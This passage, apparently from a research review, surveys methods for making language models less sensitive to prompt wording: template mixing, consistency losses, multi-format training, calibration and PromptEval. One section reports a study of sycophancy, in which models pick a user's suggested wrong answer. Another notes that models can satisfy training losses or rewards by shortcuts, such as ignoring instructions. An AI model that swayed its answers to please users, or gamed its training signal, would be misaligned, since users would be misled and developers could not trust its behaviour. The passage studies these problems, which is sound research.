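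Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, rule out extra training steps as the explanation for the benefit of using several templates per example. A model trained on one template for five passes over the data still did worse. They favour batches that each use a single template, which raised the small Llama's worst-template score from 21 to 36, while the thesis favours shuffling everything. Such differences may depend on training details. Under every method they tested, the gap between the best and worst templates remained at 40% to 57% of the average score.

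A model can also become less sensitive to prompt wording without varied training prompts. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned 12 models to produce random numbers from a stated distribution, always with the same prompt. It then reworded the prompt as a question, rewrote it as JSON, or put an unrelated sentence about the weather in front. All 12 models' errors varied less across these versions than before fine-tuning. Even on their worst version, the fine-tuned models did better than the original models did on their best. Choi's ranking experiments also suggest that, for small models, learning a task well can reduce dependence on its wording. But fine-tuning also made the errors much smaller, which leaves less room for them to vary.

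### Why the extra objectives did not transfer

PPCL and CoIN both changed what they penalise. The changes just didn't produce steadier answers on new tasks.

On familiar templates, PPCL reduced the small Llama's average divergence to 0.024, compared with 0.109 after training on one template. Training on shuffled templates without any penalty reached 0.032. This small difference is expected, because a model that gives the correct answer a high probability under every template already has similar distributions across templates, which leaves little divergence for the penalty to remove. On new tasks the divergence was 0.088 with PPCL and 0.070 after training on one template, so the penalty made the small Llama more consistent only on what it had been trained on. PPCL did better on the larger Llama, where it had the lowest variance of any method.

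The problem with CoIN is that it takes the hidden state from the last token of the correct answer, which is in the model's input during training but not when a user asks a question. At that position, CoIN separated same-question pairs from different-question pairs by 0.74 to 0.79 in cosine similarity, while no other method exceeded 0.063. Most of this advantage disappeared at the end of the prompt, where the model has to begin its answer. A model could satisfy the loss by encoding the answer already in its input, since the contrasting questions always have different answers.

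Sadrieh then moved the loss to the end of the prompt. The separation there rose to 0.61 in both small models, but the Llama's score fell by 0.4 points and the Qwen's by 4.4. In this case, bringing equivalent prompts closer together inside the models did not make either model's answers more consistent. This result is stronger evidence than the correlations between hidden states and sensitivity that Liu and Chu reported.

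### Training across answer formats

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote multiple-choice questions as true/false statements, sentences with a blank, and open questions, with three paraphrases of each. These are more than surface changes, because removing the options also removes information. But the experiment included a control that many others lack, a group of models that received the same amount of training entirely on multiple-choice questions.

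The table shows the percentage of items that the nine-billion-parameter model GLM4 answered correctly. A format counts as correct if the model was right on at least two of its three paraphrases.

| Training | At least one format | All four formats | All four, if any |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 12.1 | 15.8 |
| Extra multiple-choice questions | 81.6 | 12.1 | 14.8 |
| 30% of items in all formats, chosen at random | 90.4 | 17.0 | 18.8 |
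| 30% of items in all formats, least consistent first | 90.2 | 17.8 | 19.7 |
| Every item in all formats | 92.2 | 19.6 | 21.3 |

Training on varied formats helped where the same amount of extra multiple-choice training did not, and training on less than a third of the items gave most of the benefit. Some of the gain comes from higher accuracy rather than better agreement between formats. A model can't be right in all four formats more often than it is right in the hardest one, fill-in-the-blank sentences, where accuracy rose from 24.8% to 32.5%. Among the items the model got right in that format, the share it also got right in the other three rose from 49% to 60%. By this measure, the extra multiple-choice training also helped a little, raising the share to 53%.

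Increasing model size helped more than training did. The untrained 32-billion-parameter version answered 28.9% of its solvable items correctly in every format, a much larger share than the trained smaller model did. Training raised the larger model's share to 33.3%.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PrAg-PO*, used varied templates in reinforcement learning on maths problems. For each problem, the training program picks one of 13 templates at random and samples eight replies. A reply earns up to one point for a correct answer and up to one for following the layout its template requests, and the model learns from how each reply's score compares with those of the other seven. Before reinforcement learning, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B depended heavily on the template, as described earlier, but afterwards it was similar under different templates. Much of the dependence can therefore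 disappear, but the test covered only a model trained on varied templates, so it does not show how much the variety contributed.

### Ignoring a user's suggested answer

Consistency training uses a model's own behaviour on a plain prompt as the target when training it on an altered version of that prompt. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, applied it to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. The altered prompts were factual questions with an added remark such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?", where A is wrong. The output version records the model's reply to the plain question and trains the model to give that reply when the remark is present. The activation version trains the model to produce the same hidden states as it does on the plain question, by minimising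 the squared distance between the two sets of states over the text that both prompts share at the end.

The table gives the percentage of MMLU questions on which the model did not pick the suggested wrong answer, and the model's ordinary accuracy on the same test.

| Model | Not swayed: before | Output | Activation | Accuracy: before | Output | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 58.6 |
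| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |

Both versions worked well on the Gemma models. On Gemini, the output version gained three points, while the activation version gained almost nothing and lost 2.5 points of accuracy. Using fresh training replies mattered more than the choice of version. Gemini's accuracy fell to 66.4% when Irpan and colleagues used replies from the older GPT-3.5-Turbo.

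Matching hidden states helped here but not in Sadrieh's experiments. One likely reason is that the test questions here were new but contained the same kind of remark as in training, whereas Sadrieh changed both the tasks and the templates. The remark is also a single, recognisable piece of text that the model can learn to ignore, which a reworded instruction doesn't contain.

### Methods that leave the model unchanged

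Users of commercial models usually can't retrain them, so other methods work on the prompts or the outputs. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on eight open models and 52 tasks. Each prompt contained two worked examples and used a format like those in FormatSpread.

The best without any training was batch calibration. Like contextual calibration and PriDe, it removes a model's general preference for certain answers, but it estimates that preference from a batch of real questions. For question $x_i$ in a batch of $B$, it picks the answer $y$ with the highest value of

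$$\log p(y\mid x_i)-\frac1B\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log p(y\mid x_j).$$

Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 for one film review and 0.6 for another. Calibration keeps the first label and changes the second to "negative", because 0.6 is low for this batch. This change corrects an error if the format had inflated the probability of "positive", but introduces one if both reviews are positive.

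Batch calibration significantly reduced the spread in accuracy across prompt formats in six of the eight models and raised average accuracy in all of them. Seleznyov and colleagues then skewed each task so that the most common answer was correct for 90% of the questions. Batch calibration's average rank among the five methods worsened from 2.6 to 3.2, behind plain prompting with examples at 2.7. It takes little compute and works well when the correct answers are balanced, but users often don't know whether they are.

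Averaging the probabilities from several formats reduced the spread in four models but lowered accuracy, because one bad format could pull down the average. Fine-tuning with LoRA on varied formats gave the highest accuracy but reduced the spread in only one model, and adding a consistency penalty like PPCL's made both accuracy and spread worse. New combinations of familiar format elements made little difference to the fine-tuned models. When the training data came from another source, accuracy fell below that of plain prompting, so much of the gain had come from learning the tasks.

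Seleznyov and colleagues found that, in every model, scores varied more across formats when the model wrote out its answer than when the most probable permitted answer was selected. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across formats was about 16 points for written answers and 1.5 for the most probable permitted answer. Hua and colleagues found the reverse for the same model, but the scoring could explain the difference. Seleznyov and colleagues required written answers to match exactly instead of using a judge. Their worked examples also showed the model where to put a bare label, which suits a comparison of label probabilities.

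On ten of the tasks, the average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen2.5 7B. The two large models still had spreads of eight to ten points on single tasks, though some of this may be run-to-run variation. Asking in several formats and taking the majority answer reduced their average spreads to 1.8 and 2.8 points without lowering accuracy. Voting doesn't require access to probabilities, but it takes several requests to answer each question.

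A clearer prompt can also help. Xie and colleagues built an agent that rewrites requests using specialist terms and explicit instructions, which cut the variance in the quality of generated code by up to 40.7%. This fits the earlier finding that vague prompts cause part of the sensitivity. However, the agent has to guess the missing details, and consistently making the same wrong guess would also reduce variance.

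### Reporting the variation

Evaluators need to know how a model performs in the prompt formats people use, but running a large test in 100 templates takes 100 times as much compute as running it in one. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, which estimates the range of scores across templates from a small sample of those runs.

It spreads a limited number of runs evenly over templates and questions, then fits a model from educational testing. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer to question $j$ under template $i$ is

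$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}},$$

where $\theta_i$ is high for a template that suits the model and $\beta_j$ is high for a hard question. The fitted values fill in the runs that nobody made. On MMLU, Maia Polo and colleagues could accurately estimate the distribution of scores over 100 templates for the price of two ordinary evaluations. They suggest reporting the median as typical performance, the top 5% level as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the bottom 5% level as what an inexperienced user might get.

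PromptEval estimates a template's average score and does not make the model less sensitive to changes in the prompt. Its formula assumes that a helpful template helps on every question, but Sadrieh's interaction fraction suggests that templates often help on some questions and hurt on others. These effects can cancel out in the average, but someone who wants to know whether a particular answer would change if the question were reworded still has to reword it and run it again.

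### What a model may lose

A method that rewards identical outputs can penalize a model for following instructions. In Sadrieh's test data, only eight of the 15 templates for ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, use the same answer words. The others require different words for the same judgement. PPCL and CoIN can therefore train only on templates whose expected answers match. A developer who didn't check for this would teach the model to ignore the wording it was asked to use.

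Lu and colleagues saw a related loss when they stopped rewarding layout and rewarded only correct answers. The model largely ignored the templates' instructions and wrote free-form solutions, since a correct answer earned the same reward in any layout. Accuracy was also lower, and training collapsed after about 1,500 steps. A test that measured only whether accuracy was equal across templates could have missed that the model was ignoring their instructions.

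Consistency training carries a similar risk, because the developer decides which parts of a prompt are irrelevant. "I like answer A" should not change the answer to a sum, but it should matter when someone wants help naming a child. Irpan and colleagues used training questions that all had correct answers, and accuracy on MMLU cannot show whether a model has also started to ignore preferences it should respect.

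Rewarding correctness and layout separately can avoid part of this difficulty. Lu and colleagues' model, trained with both rewards, solved the same problem under three templates, put its reasoning in the requested tags, and added a checking step only when the template required one.
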